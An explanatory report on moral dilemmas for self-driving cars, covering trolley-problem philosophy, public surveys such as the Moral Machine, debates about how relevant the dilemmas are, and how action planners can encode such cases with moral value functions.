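# Self-driving car dilemmas and whether action planners can represent them

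## What a driving dilemma is and what an action planner does

The software in a self-driving car builds a picture of the road from cameras and other sensors, chooses what the car will do next, and operates the steering, accelerator and brakes. A driving dilemma is a situation in which every option open to the car harms someone or breaks a duty to someone. Barack Obama described one in 2016, in a remark that Poole and Mackworth (2023) present to AI students in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 2.1*. He said the car can swerve to avoid a pedestrian, but then it may hit a wall and kill the person inside. He called this a moral decision and asked who was setting up the rules.

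This report uses an invented example, the failed-brakes case, to compare the methods that follow. A self-driving car with one passenger is coming down a street when its brakes fail. Two people are crossing ahead, too close to get out of the way in time. One person is standing on the verge on one side of the road, and a concrete barrier runs along the other. If the car goes straight on, the two people die. If it steers to the verge, the person there dies. If it steers into the barrier, the passenger dies. The car has no other options, and the result of each is certain. Real streets don't offer such clear options or certain results, and any method for real cars must eventually work without that certainty.

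A human driver in that street would probably react before deciding anything. Boedecker, Burgard and colleagues (2019), in the University of Freiburg lecture *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence 16. AI & Ethics*, observe that a car reacts so much faster that it might be able to make a decision when a human could not. A human driver's crash is a misfortune, but the car's is the output of a program that somebody wrote beforehand, with time to think.

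### The runaway trolley

Philosophers discussed a version of this case involving a tram long before it was applied to cars. The English philosopher Philippa Foot published it in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the year abortion became legal in the UK, as Edmonds (2025) recalls in *Thought experiment 10*. Foot imagines a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot thinks we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man. She compares the driver with a judge who faces a mob holding five hostages. The mob will kill them unless the judge produces a culprit for some crime, and he can do so only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This would also sacrifice one person to save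 five, but most of us are appalled by the idea.

The two versions that most people know today came later, from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, begins by giving Foot's driver brakes that fail when he steps on them, which makes him the nearest relative of the car in the failed-brakes case. Then she takes the driver away. In the switch version he has fainted, and a bystander beside the track can throw a switch that turns the trolley from the five workmen onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a very fat man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to shove him over the railing into its path. Thomson thought that the bystander may throw the switch, though she allowed that some people feel uneasy about it. Everybody to whom she put the footbridge said that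 you may not push. (She later changed her mind about the switch: in *Turning the Trolley*, of 2008, she argued that the bystander must leave it alone.)

One person dies and five live in both cases, and the common view that doing harm is worse than allowing it doesn't explain why they should differ. *The Trolley Problem*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Colorado, objects that the agent harms the one person in either case, by pulling a lever or by pushing a man. Foot's own answer was close to the common view. She held that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to bring aid. Her driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can, whereas the judge would be injuring one man in order to aid others. This works well for the driver and the judge but badly for the bystander, as Thomson saw, because a bystander who does nothing injures nobody.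 He merely fails to save five, so Foot's rule would forbid him to touch the switch.

A better candidate is the victim's role. The man on the footbridge is used to stop the trolley, while the death of the man on the side track does nothing to help save the five. Foot draws the same contrast between her own two cases. If the man on the narrow track survives by finding a foothold in the tunnel wall, the driver has no reason to kill him. If the judge's victim proves hard to hang, the judge has to kill him some other way, because his plan requires the death. Thomson considers a similar test, which asks whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The agent could do so at the switch but not on the footbridge. She concludes that this test is too simple and bases her own account on rights. On this account, pushing a man off a bridge wrongs him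 even if he lands unhurt, while turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself wrong anyone.

Philosophers have not settled which of these accounts is right, but all of them depend on how the harm comes about, which the number of deaths does not show. Thomson warns against treating an act as "a solid nugget, without internal structure", and a program that stores only the final death toll treats every act that way.

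The failed-brakes case is more like the switch case than the footbridge case, because nobody's body is used to stop the car. If the person on the verge were not there, swerving onto it would still save the two people ahead. Unlike the switch case, it has two alternatives to going straight on. Swerving onto the verge or into the barrier would kill one person, so counting lives rules out going straight on but can't decide between the other two. One of those two people is the passenger, and the car might have a special obligation to its passenger. Thomson mentions that some people distinguish the trolley driver from the bystander because the trolley company has made the driver responsible for his passengers and for anyone else his trolley might harm. Thomson also observes that the driver would drive his trolley into the five just by sitting there. The car likewise kills two people if it leaves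 its steering as it is, and whoever writes the software has to decide whether that counts as something the car does.

Three kinds of moral view recur in this report. A utilitarian view holds that one ought to do whatever has the best overall outcome. A deontological view, in the simple form researchers have given to planners, holds that an action is permissible if it is good or neutral in itself, whatever its consequences. The double-effect view holds that one may accept a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good and sufficiently important aim, but may not intend the harm or use it as a means. The deontological view stated here is much cruder than most philosophers who reject utilitarianism would accept. Kamm (2024) describes nonconsequentialists as people who deny that it is always right to bring about the greater good, but who need not deny that consequences matter.

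### What an action planner does

Action planning is the branch of AI that studies how to work out a course of action before carrying it out. An action planner is a program that takes a start state, a set of actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to the goal.

Three variables describe the kitchen. The kettle is empty or full, the water is cold or hot, and the cup is empty or has tea in it. A fact is a statement that one variable has one value, such as "kettle = empty". A state is a set of facts with exactly one for every variable. An action has a precondition, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and an effect, which is what it changes. It can also have a cost, measured here in minutes.

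| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| fill the kettle | kettle = empty | kettle = full | 1 |
| boil the water | kettle = full | water = hot | 3 |
| brew the tea | water = hot | cup = tea | 2 |

At the start, the kettle is empty, the water is cold and the cup is empty. The goal is "cup = tea", which is only a partial description of the end state because it doesn't specify the state of the kettle. The variables, actions, start state and goal make up the planning task, which is all the planner is given. The planner looks for actions whose preconditions hold in the start state and finds only one, filling the kettle. It works out the state that would follow and repeats the process until it reaches a state in which the goal holds. The resulting plan is to fill, boil and brew, which takes six minutes. Many planners also have an empty action, which has no precondition or effect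 and lets a time step go by. Doing nothing is a real option when driving, because other things on the road keep moving.

Three variables with two values each give eight possible states, few enough to check by hand. Thirty such variables give more than a billion, so planning well depends largely on not examining most of them. Some planners stop at any plan that works, and others keep looking for the best one. According to Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, these two aims had been the main concern of research in classical planning, where the planner knows the start state and every action has a predictable result.

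We can now add a variable for the neighbour's cup, which is full of tea, and an action for taking that tea. Its precondition is that the neighbour's cup is full, its effects are that your cup has tea and the neighbour's is empty, and it takes one minute. A planner that looks for the quickest plan will return this one. It has solved the task correctly, because nothing in the task marks theft as worse than boiling water. Boedecker and colleagues give a grimmer example, in which you go out and ask a household robot to take care of the children and keep them quiet so as not to upset the neighbours, and you come home to find the house quiet because the children are dead.

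The failed-brakes case shows the same gap and adds a problem with choosing the goal. If the goal is for all four people to be alive at the end, no sequence of actions achieves it, so the planner reports that the task has no solution just when the car most needs one. If the goal is for the car to come to rest, all three options achieve it, and the planner chooses by cost, if it considers cost at all. If cost means damage to the car, the concrete barrier will rank last, for a reason unrelated to the passenger. So a planner can easily describe who would be alive and who dead after each option, but it has no way to represent that one outcome, or one way of reaching it, is worse than another.

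Following the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, Boedecker and colleagues list the minimum a machine would need in order to act morally: beliefs about the world, intentions or similar attitudes in favour of something, moral knowledge, and the ability to compute what its actions can lead to. A planner has rough counterparts to all of these except moral knowledge. Its current state corresponds to beliefs, its goal corresponds to an intention, and it computes the consequences of actions. Planners are therefore a more natural place to put ethics than they might seem, provided the ethics can be written in a form they can use.

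### Where the decision falls in driving software

Engineers usually divide the planning part of driving software into layers, each with its own time span. No car runs on a single planner like the one for making tea. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, by Chauvier and Dogan, introduces the car's planning through a model of how human drivers solve problems.

The route layer uses a map to turn a destination into a list of roads, typically the quickest, and may run only once or twice in a journey. The manoeuvre layer decides how to respond to the traffic around the car over the next several seconds, such as whether to keep the lane or change it, overtake the cyclist or wait, and stop for the person at the crossing or carry on. The trajectory layer turns the chosen manoeuvre into a trajectory, which is the car's path over the next few seconds and its speed at each moment. It recomputes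 the trajectory many times during the manoeuvre. Below that, a controller turns the trajectory into steering angles and brake pressure.

The failed-brakes case seems to belong mainly to the manoeuvre layer, where the options are few and distinct, as in a planning task. This is the layer that an action planner resembles most. The route and trajectory layers also affect the outcome. The route layer sent the car down this street instead of the main road, which determined who would be in front of it if anything went wrong. The trajectory layer sets the angle at which the car hits the barrier, which in a real crash could decide whether the passenger lives. Long before any brakes fail, it also sets how much room the car leaves between itself and people on the verge. This layer computes in metres and metres per second and does not use facts like "passenger = alive", so a moral rule stated in such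 facts has to be translated before it can be applied there. Some newer systems replace several of the layers with one neural network trained on driving data, and such a system may have no list of options for a moral rule to apply to.

### From single actions to whole plans

Ethical theory helps less here than one might expect. Boedecker and colleagues note that it is mainly about whether a single action is permissible, while a planner returns a sequence of actions. Lindner and colleagues explain that a utilitarian cannot judge a plan by checking each action separately, because that would forbid any step that makes things temporarily worse, even if it is necessary for a much better result later. Crossing the centre line to give a cyclist more room is an example of such a step.

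The test can also be too lenient. Suppose the car in the failed-brakes case needs two small turns of the wheel to reach the verge, where a person is standing. Neither turn alone would take the car as far as that person, so both pass a test that checks each turn separately, even though together they kill the person.

The Freiburg lecture took place on 24 July 2019 as part of a general introduction to AI. Its slides are available as a repost, but the University of Freiburg's *Lectures in summer semester 2019* (2019) lists the course with the same five lecturers (Joschka Boedecker, Wolfram Burgard, Frank Hutter, Bernhard Nebel and Michael Tangermann) and includes action planning among its topics. On the last slide, the lecturers concluded that self-driving cars have to cope with dilemmas and added, "There is no theory about ethics in action planning."

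Taken alone, the sentence is stronger than the lecturers can have meant. According to the next line on the slide, ethical judgment can be generalised from actions to plans, and the lecturers do this for several moral principles in the preceding slides. Nebel had also already worked on the subject with Lindner and colleagues, who had a version of their paper out in 2018. The lecturers had a set of definitions and some proofs about how hard the definitions are to apply, and it is fair to say that this is not yet a theory. They had asked how to judge a plan, how to evaluate the choice of a goal, and how to generate a permissible plan. In the slides, they answer only the first question, and only for a world in which every action has a known result.

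Three questions remain. Can a planner represent a situation like the failed-brakes case in enough detail to capture the moral differences, including whether a death is a means to the plan's goal or only a side effect? What would have to be added to the planning task, besides variables, actions, a start state and a goal, before a program could judge a whole plan? Would the result be useful to a car on a real road?

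## Which dilemmas arise on the road, and how much they matter

A planner that could handle the failed-brakes case would be of little use if nothing like that case ever happened. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, points out that the brakes on modern vehicles rarely fail and seldom fail without warning, and that a self-driving car should require a service long before they do. But other situations can also leave a car with no harmless option, and these raise different moral questions.

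In an unavoidable collision, the car will hit somebody, and its steering only affects whom it hits. Davnall collects several examples from other philosophers, including one by Patrick Lin in which a car can swerve left into an eight-year-old girl or right into an 80-year-old grandmother. If it goes straight on, it kills both. As in the failed-brakes case, counting lives rules out going straight on but doesn't settle which way to swerve.

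Other cases set the people inside the car against the people outside it. In an example by Fiona Woollard, three drunken pedestrians stumble into a 40 mph road, and the car can miss them only by swerving into a wall, which puts the mother and child inside at risk. The pedestrians outnumber the passengers, but they caused the danger. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids describe a case in which the passengers are the larger group. A heavy truck veers towards a car with five people in it, and the car can escape only by mounting the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian.

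Far more often, the car merely shifts some risk or inconvenience from one road user to another, and nobody is about to die. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes a crossing that the car can't see properly. Slowing down protects anyone who might step out but delays everyone who wants to get somewhere, while keeping the same speed leaves the pedestrian with the risk.

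In the failed-brakes case, a collision is unavoidable and the passenger is one of the possible victims. Whoever programs the car therefore has to decide how much the passenger counts, and researchers have asked the public the same question.

### Surveys about sacrificing the passenger

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, reports six online surveys run between June and November 2015. The researchers recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, and paid them 25 cents each. In the first survey, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When asked for the most moral way to program the car, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), participants gave a median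 answer of 85.

In the second survey, only 23% of the 451 participants approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians, and participants strongly preferred the sacrifice when it would save five or more. The failed-brakes case has two people in the road, so it falls in the range where the surveys are least useful to a programmer.

Participants were less willing to buy such a car than to approve of it. In Bonnefon and colleagues' third survey, 259 participants imagined riding in the car with another person, in some versions a member of their family. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale for morality, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. The fourth survey found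 much the same when it asked 267 participants to divide 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would like other cars to minimise casualties but has a reason to ride in one that doesn't. The usual remedy is a law that binds everyone. Participants in the fifth survey didn't want one, although they were somewhat readier to impose a duty of self-sacrifice on software than on human drivers. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. If self-driving cars prevent many ordinary crashes, a law that makes them sacrifice their passengers could therefore cause more deaths by putting buyers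 off than it prevents in the rare crashes to which it applies.

These were imaginary purchases of a product that hardly anyone could buy in 2015, and participants had just read about how it might kill them. The researchers describe the gap as public sentiment at the start of a new issue, which may not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, a 2018 paper on the same subject, warns against drawing early conclusions from surveys like these. The purchase figures are therefore weak evidence about future sales. They are better evidence that people can approve of a rule without agreeing to live under it, since the researchers found that pattern with more than one way of asking.

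Later experiments found that people's moral judgements change with the perspective they take. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, participants who took the pedestrian's perspective were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the passenger's were the least. Every group became more willing as the number of pedestrians grew, but some differences between perspectives remained even when the pedestrians heavily outnumbered the passenger. A programmer who wants to follow public opinion must therefore first decide which perspective people should take when they are asked.

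People also hold self-driving cars to a stricter standard than human drivers. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, participants always rated an action as more justified when a human driver took it than when an autonomous vehicle did. In both cases, they preferred the action that saved the most lives. Manufacturers would therefore be taking a risk if they assumed the public would excuse a car for everything it would excuse in a frightened driver.

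### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It showed each visitor 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed, and the visitor chose which of two groups the car should kill. The groups differed in size and membership: passengers or pedestrians, people or pets, young or old, fit or unfit, people of higher or lower social status, and pedestrians who were obeying the law or breaking it. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. The failed-brakes case would fit the website if its third option were removed.

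*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reports 1.3 million respondents from 233 countries and territories. Their strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though preferences varied considerably between cultures. The survey site went viral and its visitors chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of humanity. Many also left before the end or answered more than once. The paper kept only people who answered all 13 dilemmas and took part just once, which left 51,122 users.

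Awad and colleagues acknowledged a limitation that matters more for engineering, as *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports. Every dilemma assumed that the car could, with complete certainty, recognise the characters and predict who would live and die, which a real car cannot do.

Some researchers nevertheless want to use the answers to develop software. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* describes turning the scenarios into comparative costs as the first step towards a model that could make such decisions ethically. In *The folly of trolleys*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, Roff (2018) objects that experiments like this one only establish what the participants think, which may differ from what morality requires. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a trolley case involves one person making one choice, whereas society has to choose rules for everyone,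 and people who disagree about morality will need to compromise.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, agrees that the public must find the rules acceptable, but denies that choosing them is only a matter of adding up preferences. If a majority endorsed an immoral rule, there would still be a moral reason to reject it. For example, if most people answering the Moral Machine's questions would rather kill a poor pedestrian than a rich one, that is no reason to build a car that does so, and the law may forbid it.

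### Are trolley cases relevant to driving?

Roff and other critics argue for setting these dilemmas aside altogether because they hardly ever happen, real outcomes are uncertain, driving software doesn't choose between victims, and preventing crashes matters more than deciding who should die in them. Each claim is partly true, but they do not all support the same conclusion.

According to Keeling, Himmelreich argues that these dilemmas are rare because a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid them, while a car going too fast to avoid them probably lacks the control to choose whom to hit. This is a good reason to expect few such dilemmas, but it doesn't rule them all out. Keeling gives the example of a bus swerving into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge, and it may well have enough control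 to do either.

Rare events also add up when there are enough cars. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case arose once in every 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year. But that rate is only a supposition, so the calculation can't establish how common the cases are. Bonnefon and colleagues avoid the need for an estimate by arguing that the programming must include some rule for these situations even if they never arise.

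Keeling goes further and argues that trolley cases could still be relevant even if no car ever meets one. He compares them to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, yet the law describes many real gases well. Similarly, a trolley case removes everything except the feature under study, such as the difference between killing someone and letting them die, to show whether that feature matters morally. The comparison is persuasive up to a point. Physicists can measure real gases to find out where the gas law fails, but we have no comparable way to test a moral principle in real traffic. Keeling himself speaks only of a reasonable hope that the results will carry over to real cases.

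Uncertainty is a more serious difficulty. Nyholm and Smids hold that reasoning about risks is different in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard model of decision-making under risk. The car doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in, so it gives each world w a credence, cr(w), which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An action a leads to an outcome x in each world, and a value function v gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it is morally. The most familiar rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value:

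expected value of a = cr(w₁) × v(x₁) + … + cr(wₙ) × v(xₙ)

According to Keeling, trolley cases help determine v, which the model needs whether or not anything is uncertain. Suppose that in the failed-brakes case the software estimates a 40% chance that the person on the verge will jump clear, while steering into the barrier is still certain to kill the passenger. If every death counts as −1, steering onto the verge has an expected value of −0.6 and steering into the barrier −1, so the car should choose the verge. If a bystander's death instead counts as −2, because bystanders never agreed to ride in the car, the expected value of choosing the verge falls to −1.2, and the car should choose the barrier. Better sensors would make the 40% estimate more accurate, but they would not show which weight is right.

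Davnall rejects this division between outcomes and risks, using an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. A city that builds a sports stadium accepts a small risk that construction workers will die. The dispute is over how much to spend on safety, which is a question about risk from the start, and it would be absurd to settle it by first asking how much entertainment is worth one certain death. Keeling's model can represent the stadium, because he allows an outcome to include facts about how it came about. But ordinary driving requires us to know how much danger one person may impose on another for the sake of convenience, and we can't learn that from a trolley case, in which somebody is certain to die. Keeling's reply therefore supports using trolley cases as one source of moral information, but not as a complete one.

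The claim about software has two versions. Roff's starts from how she expects driving software to work. A car with imperfect sensors will probably use a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the agent never sees the true state of the world and acts on probabilities. It will make a long sequence of decisions, each affecting the next, and learn how to make them from rewards over many rounds of training. To teach it about trolley cases, engineers would have to train it on hundreds or thousands of them and specify the right answers beforehand. Learning from real mistakes would be worse still. Roff mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who taught a drone to fly by letting it crash more than 11,500 times.

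This matters for action planners in particular, because they use explicit facts, actions and rules, and Himmelreich thinks such programs don't fit with neural networks. Keeling concedes that the objection is decisive against what he calls collision optimisation algorithms, which take a dilemma as input and return the permitted actions. One of these, by the philosopher Derek Leben, compares everyone's chances of survival under each action and picks the action that gives its worst-off person the best chance. Keeling doubts that a car could know those chances, or even how many people were involved. In the failed-brakes case, where the chances are known, every option leaves somebody with no chance of survival, so the rule as Keeling describes it gives no way to choose between them.

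He keeps the trolley cases but uses them for a different purpose. Utilitarians distinguish a criterion of rightness, which explains why an action is right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Trolley cases can help to find the criterion, which engineers and philosophers can then use to examine a design without programming the car with a list of victims. Roff's own proposals are closer to this than her title suggests. She wants engineers to be open about the objectives and rewards they choose. Rewards that penalise both hitting a pedestrian and delaying a passenger already imply a relative weight for each, even if the engineer never considered a trolley case.

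Davnall argues from physics that when a person or object is within the car's stopping distance, braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice. Any swerve that avoids a collision has to be sharp for the car's speed. Tyres have limited grip, and hard steering takes some of the grip that braking needs, so a swerving car may go out of control on a street full of people. The car is also unlikely to know enough about its surroundings to be sure that a swerve is worth this danger. Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X laboratory, had said in 2016 that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'".

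For a car alone on the road with working brakes, this is the critics' strongest argument. It would resolve Lin's dilemma of the girl and the grandmother, since the car should brake and not try to choose between them. However, Davnall restricts the main argument to a single vehicle, and real roads are busier. With a lorry close behind, braking hard may cause a worse crash than steering gently round an obstacle. The argument also assumes a properly serviced car, so it does not cover the failed-brakes case. That case remains useful for comparing methods, but it is not a typical emergency.

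In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez argue that the dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use and should not inform engineering or policy. They say that safety will improve through cars that are better at avoiding harm. The figures that Roff cites support this priority. The United States had more than 5.5 million crashes and more than 30,000 road deaths a year, and over 40% of the fatal crashes involved some combination of alcohol, drugs, distraction and tiredness. Roff estimates that at least 12,000 fewer people would die each year if everybody used self-driving cars, and no rule about whom to hit could save a comparable number. De Freitas and a different group of colleagues later turned to practical testing in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*. They start from the idea that we presume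 people who pass a driving test have the common sense to behave ethically in new situations, but probably shouldn't presume this of a car.

Keeling agrees that trolley cases won't make a car better at avoiding harm, but says that isn't their purpose. He disputes the idea that harm is all that matters. He imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcycle will hit the crowd and kill people. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the motorcycle away from the crowd. A car programmed only to minimise total harm would have to ram him. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, and most people would probably agree. So a manufacturer can spend nearly all its effort on prevention, as De Freitas and colleagues would wish, and still need to decide what its cars may do to one person to protect others.

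### Everyday conflicts

Himmelreich thinks the hard questions are in ordinary traffic. "Extreme situations are a distraction", he writes, and a crosswalk is hard enough. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that cars distribute risk between road users all the time, whether their programmers intend it or not. A car between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry can give more room to one only by giving less to the other, and it can't escape the choice by hitting the brakes. (Dividing such risks is the business of the trajectory layer.)

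Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles about an ordinary conflict of this kind. Twelve worked at universities and six in industry, and most were based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The interviews began with open questions about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and the researchers sorted the answers into thirteen kinds of reason, including safety, traffic law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, local custom and the environment. One expert said that a car allowed to take no risk might never move.

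The experts then watched a video in which an automated car is taking its passenger to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The car may not legally cross the solid double yellow lines into the opposite lane. That lane is empty, but there is no safe passing zone in sight. Experts who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Several others predicted that the human driver would lose patience, take over and overtake.

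Only one expert, who was also the only specialist in the legal side of automated vehicles, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should overtake even if that meant breaking the rule, because a car that follows too closely can frighten the cyclist and a slow one holds up the traffic behind. The experts also disagreed about whether it was safer to avoid the manoeuvre or to keep traffic moving. Suryana and colleagues conclude that experts put safety first and support obeying traffic law only if it does not defeat more important aims.

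Interviews with eighteen people recruited through the researchers' own contacts and referrals can't establish a professional consensus. The questions about the video also asked mainly for predictions, so the experts who said what the car should do were largely volunteering that opinion. Some of the disagreement was about the law. One expert pointed out that in Britain a driver may overtake a cyclist who is going slower than 10 mph. The interviews are more useful for identifying what a planner would have to represent. The options differ in whether a rule is broken, the passenger is late or the cyclist is nervous, while "Cyclist = alive" is true whether or not the car overtakes.

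It is debatable whether squeezing past a cyclist poses a driving dilemma at all, since overtaking breaks a legal duty and staying behind may only make someone late. But the choice is more serious than it looks, because a company that installs the same software in all its cars decides for every cyclist they meet, whereas a human driver decides only for the cyclist ahead. If that software gives slightly too much weight to the passenger's time, cyclists as a group will bear the extra risk, and the error may not be evident from any single crash.

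## Writing a dilemma down as a planning task

An engineer who gave the failed-brakes case to an ordinary planner might begin with two variables, one for the steering wheel and one for the car's position. Two actions turn the wheel, one towards the verge and the other towards the barrier. The car starts short of the crossing and rolls on whichever actions are taken. If the only goal is "car = past the crossing" and the planner minimises the number of actions, it returns the empty plan, and the car kills two people. The search worked correctly, but the task has no variable for the people on the crossing, so their deaths don't affect which plan is chosen.

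Adding a variable for the two people makes no difference by itself, because their deaths would still affect neither the goal nor the cost. If the engineer also changes the goal to "two people = alive", steering to the verge and steering into the barrier both reach it with one action, and the planner returns whichever it finds first. The order in which the engineer typed in the two actions could then determine whether the passenger or the person on the verge dies.

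### Why a cost for each death is not enough

The obvious remedy is to assign a cost to each death. Planners usually attach costs to actions, but here the cost has to attach to the result, because people die when the car keeps rolling. If each of the two steering actions costs 1, going straight on still costs 0, because it involves no action. One way to put a cost on results is to use soft goals, which a planner may leave unmet for a penalty. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021) shows how to translate ethical rules into soft goals in PDDL, the standard language for planning tasks. With a soft goal for each person's survival, going straight on costs 2 and either swerve costs 1.

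Another way is to alter the search. A* (pronounced "A star") is a common search method that keeps extending whichever partial plan has the lowest score f:

f = g + h

Here g is the cost of the actions so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, a master's project at the University of Freiburg, adds a moral penalty m with a weight w greater than 1:

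f = g + w × m + h

In the simplest version, m is the number of morally bad facts in the state the partial plan has reached, so the search delays exploring plans that lead through harmful states. Benninger calls this version an approximation because it ignores whether the agent caused the harm.

A cost that depends only on the number of deaths cannot distinguish the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. In both, the cost is 5 for doing nothing and 1 for acting, so it favours the same choice. Assigning a higher cost to each death doesn't help, since it raises all four figures in proportion. Most people think the cases differ, and a planning task that reflects this view must record something besides the number of deaths. Lindner and colleagues make the same observation about utilitarianism in an early version of their paper, noting that it seeks the highest utility "regardless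 of what the agent causes and intends".

### The parts of the formalism

Lindner and colleagues start from SAS+, a notation for planning tasks in which a variable can have any finite number of values. For example, one variable can record whether a tram is at the start, on the left track or on the right track. They extend SAS+ so that it can describe a trolley case and a program can judge what happens in it.

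The first extension is the conditional effect, which depends on the state in which the agent acts. For example, pulling a lever moves it to the right if it was on the left, and to the left if it was on the right. Conditional effects let the modeller (whoever writes the planning task) describe this as a single action. If two effects conflict, their conditions must be mutually exclusive, so that no action can leave the lever on both sides.

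A runaway tram also requires exogenous events, which move it without any action by the agent. Time in the formalism runs in steps, and each event has a list of times. It occurs at each listed time if its precondition holds and it would change anything. The planner cannot leave events out, because it could then solve every trolley case by letting the tram stand still. Within each step the agent acts before the events occur, so if the bystander pulls the lever in the first step, the lever already points the other way when the tram moves.

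Several events can happen in the same step, as long as none prevents another and no two set the same variable to different values. This rule guarantees that every sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, but real traffic would often break it. If a van and a motorcycle are both heading for the same gap, each one's movement affects whether the other can get through, and the modeller would have to combine the two movements into one event with a condition for every possibility.

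The empty action lets the agent wait, and it also lets the program count harm that occurs after a plan's other actions are finished. Suppose a plan consists of one action and somebody dies in the second step. If the program stopped when the plan ran out, it would count everyone as alive. Lindner and colleagues therefore pad short plans with empty actions until the last event has happened. Benninger does the same when comparing a plan with shortened versions of itself, so that a version can't look best merely because it ends before the harm occurs.

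All this describes what can happen but not whether it is good or bad. That is the work of the moral value function, u, which gives a number to every fact and to every action the agent can perform. Events get no number. The numbers can be any real numbers and not just −1, 0 and 1, because a utilitarian needs to know how bad something is as well as whether it is bad. The value of a whole outcome is the sum of the values of all the facts in the final state s:

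u(s) = u(fact 1) + u(fact 2) + … + u(fact n)

This sum does not include the values of the actions. Those values are for principles that judge an act in itself, and they need not agree with the values of the facts. A modeller may give an action the value 0 even if it kills someone, or a negative value even if all its effects are good. Lindner and colleagues allow this to accommodate the deontological view.

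### The switch and the footbridge

Their encoding of the switch case, written out in words, is short:

| Part of the task | Content |
|---|---|
| Variables | one man: alive or dead; five men: alive or dead; tram: start, left track or right track; lever: left or right |
| Action | pull: the lever moves to the other side |
| Event at times 1 and 2 | advance: a tram at the start moves onto the track the lever points to; a tram on the right track kills the five men; a tram on the left track kills the one man |
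| Start state | everyone alive, tram at the start, lever on the right |
| Goal | five men = alive |
| Values | five men: +5 alive, −5 dead; one man: +1 alive, −1 dead; everything else, including the action: 0 |

If the bystander does nothing, the tram moves onto the right track at time 1 and kills the five men at time 2. The final state contains one living man and five dead ones, for a total of 1 − 5 = −4. If she pulls the lever in the first step, the tram goes left and kills the one man, and the total is 5 − 1 = 4. Pulling it in the second step has no effect, because the tram has already left the start.

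The footbridge dilemma needs only two variables: whether the big man is on the bridge or dead on the track, and whether the five men are alive or dead. The action "push" has the precondition that the big man is on the bridge and the effect that he is dead on the track. At time 1 the tram advances, and it kills the five men if the big man is still on the bridge. The facts have the same values as before, so the totals are again −4 for doing nothing and 4 for pushing.

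The encodings still differ in two ways that the totals don't show. First, Lindner and colleagues give "push" a value of −1 and "pull" a value of 0. Nothing else in the task requires this. They assume that pushing is inherently bad, and a modeller who disagreed could give both actions a value of 0. The second difference is in how the tram moves. On the footbridge, whether the five men die depends on where the big man is, whereas at the switch nothing depends on whether the one man lives. The test for harm used as a means relies on this difference, which a program can find by altering the task and running it again, even if nobody has labelled the big man as a means.

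The footbridge encoding uses a single value for "dead on the track", so the task can't represent a man who lands on the track, stops the tram and survives. To include that possibility, the modeller would need separate variables for his location and whether he is alive.

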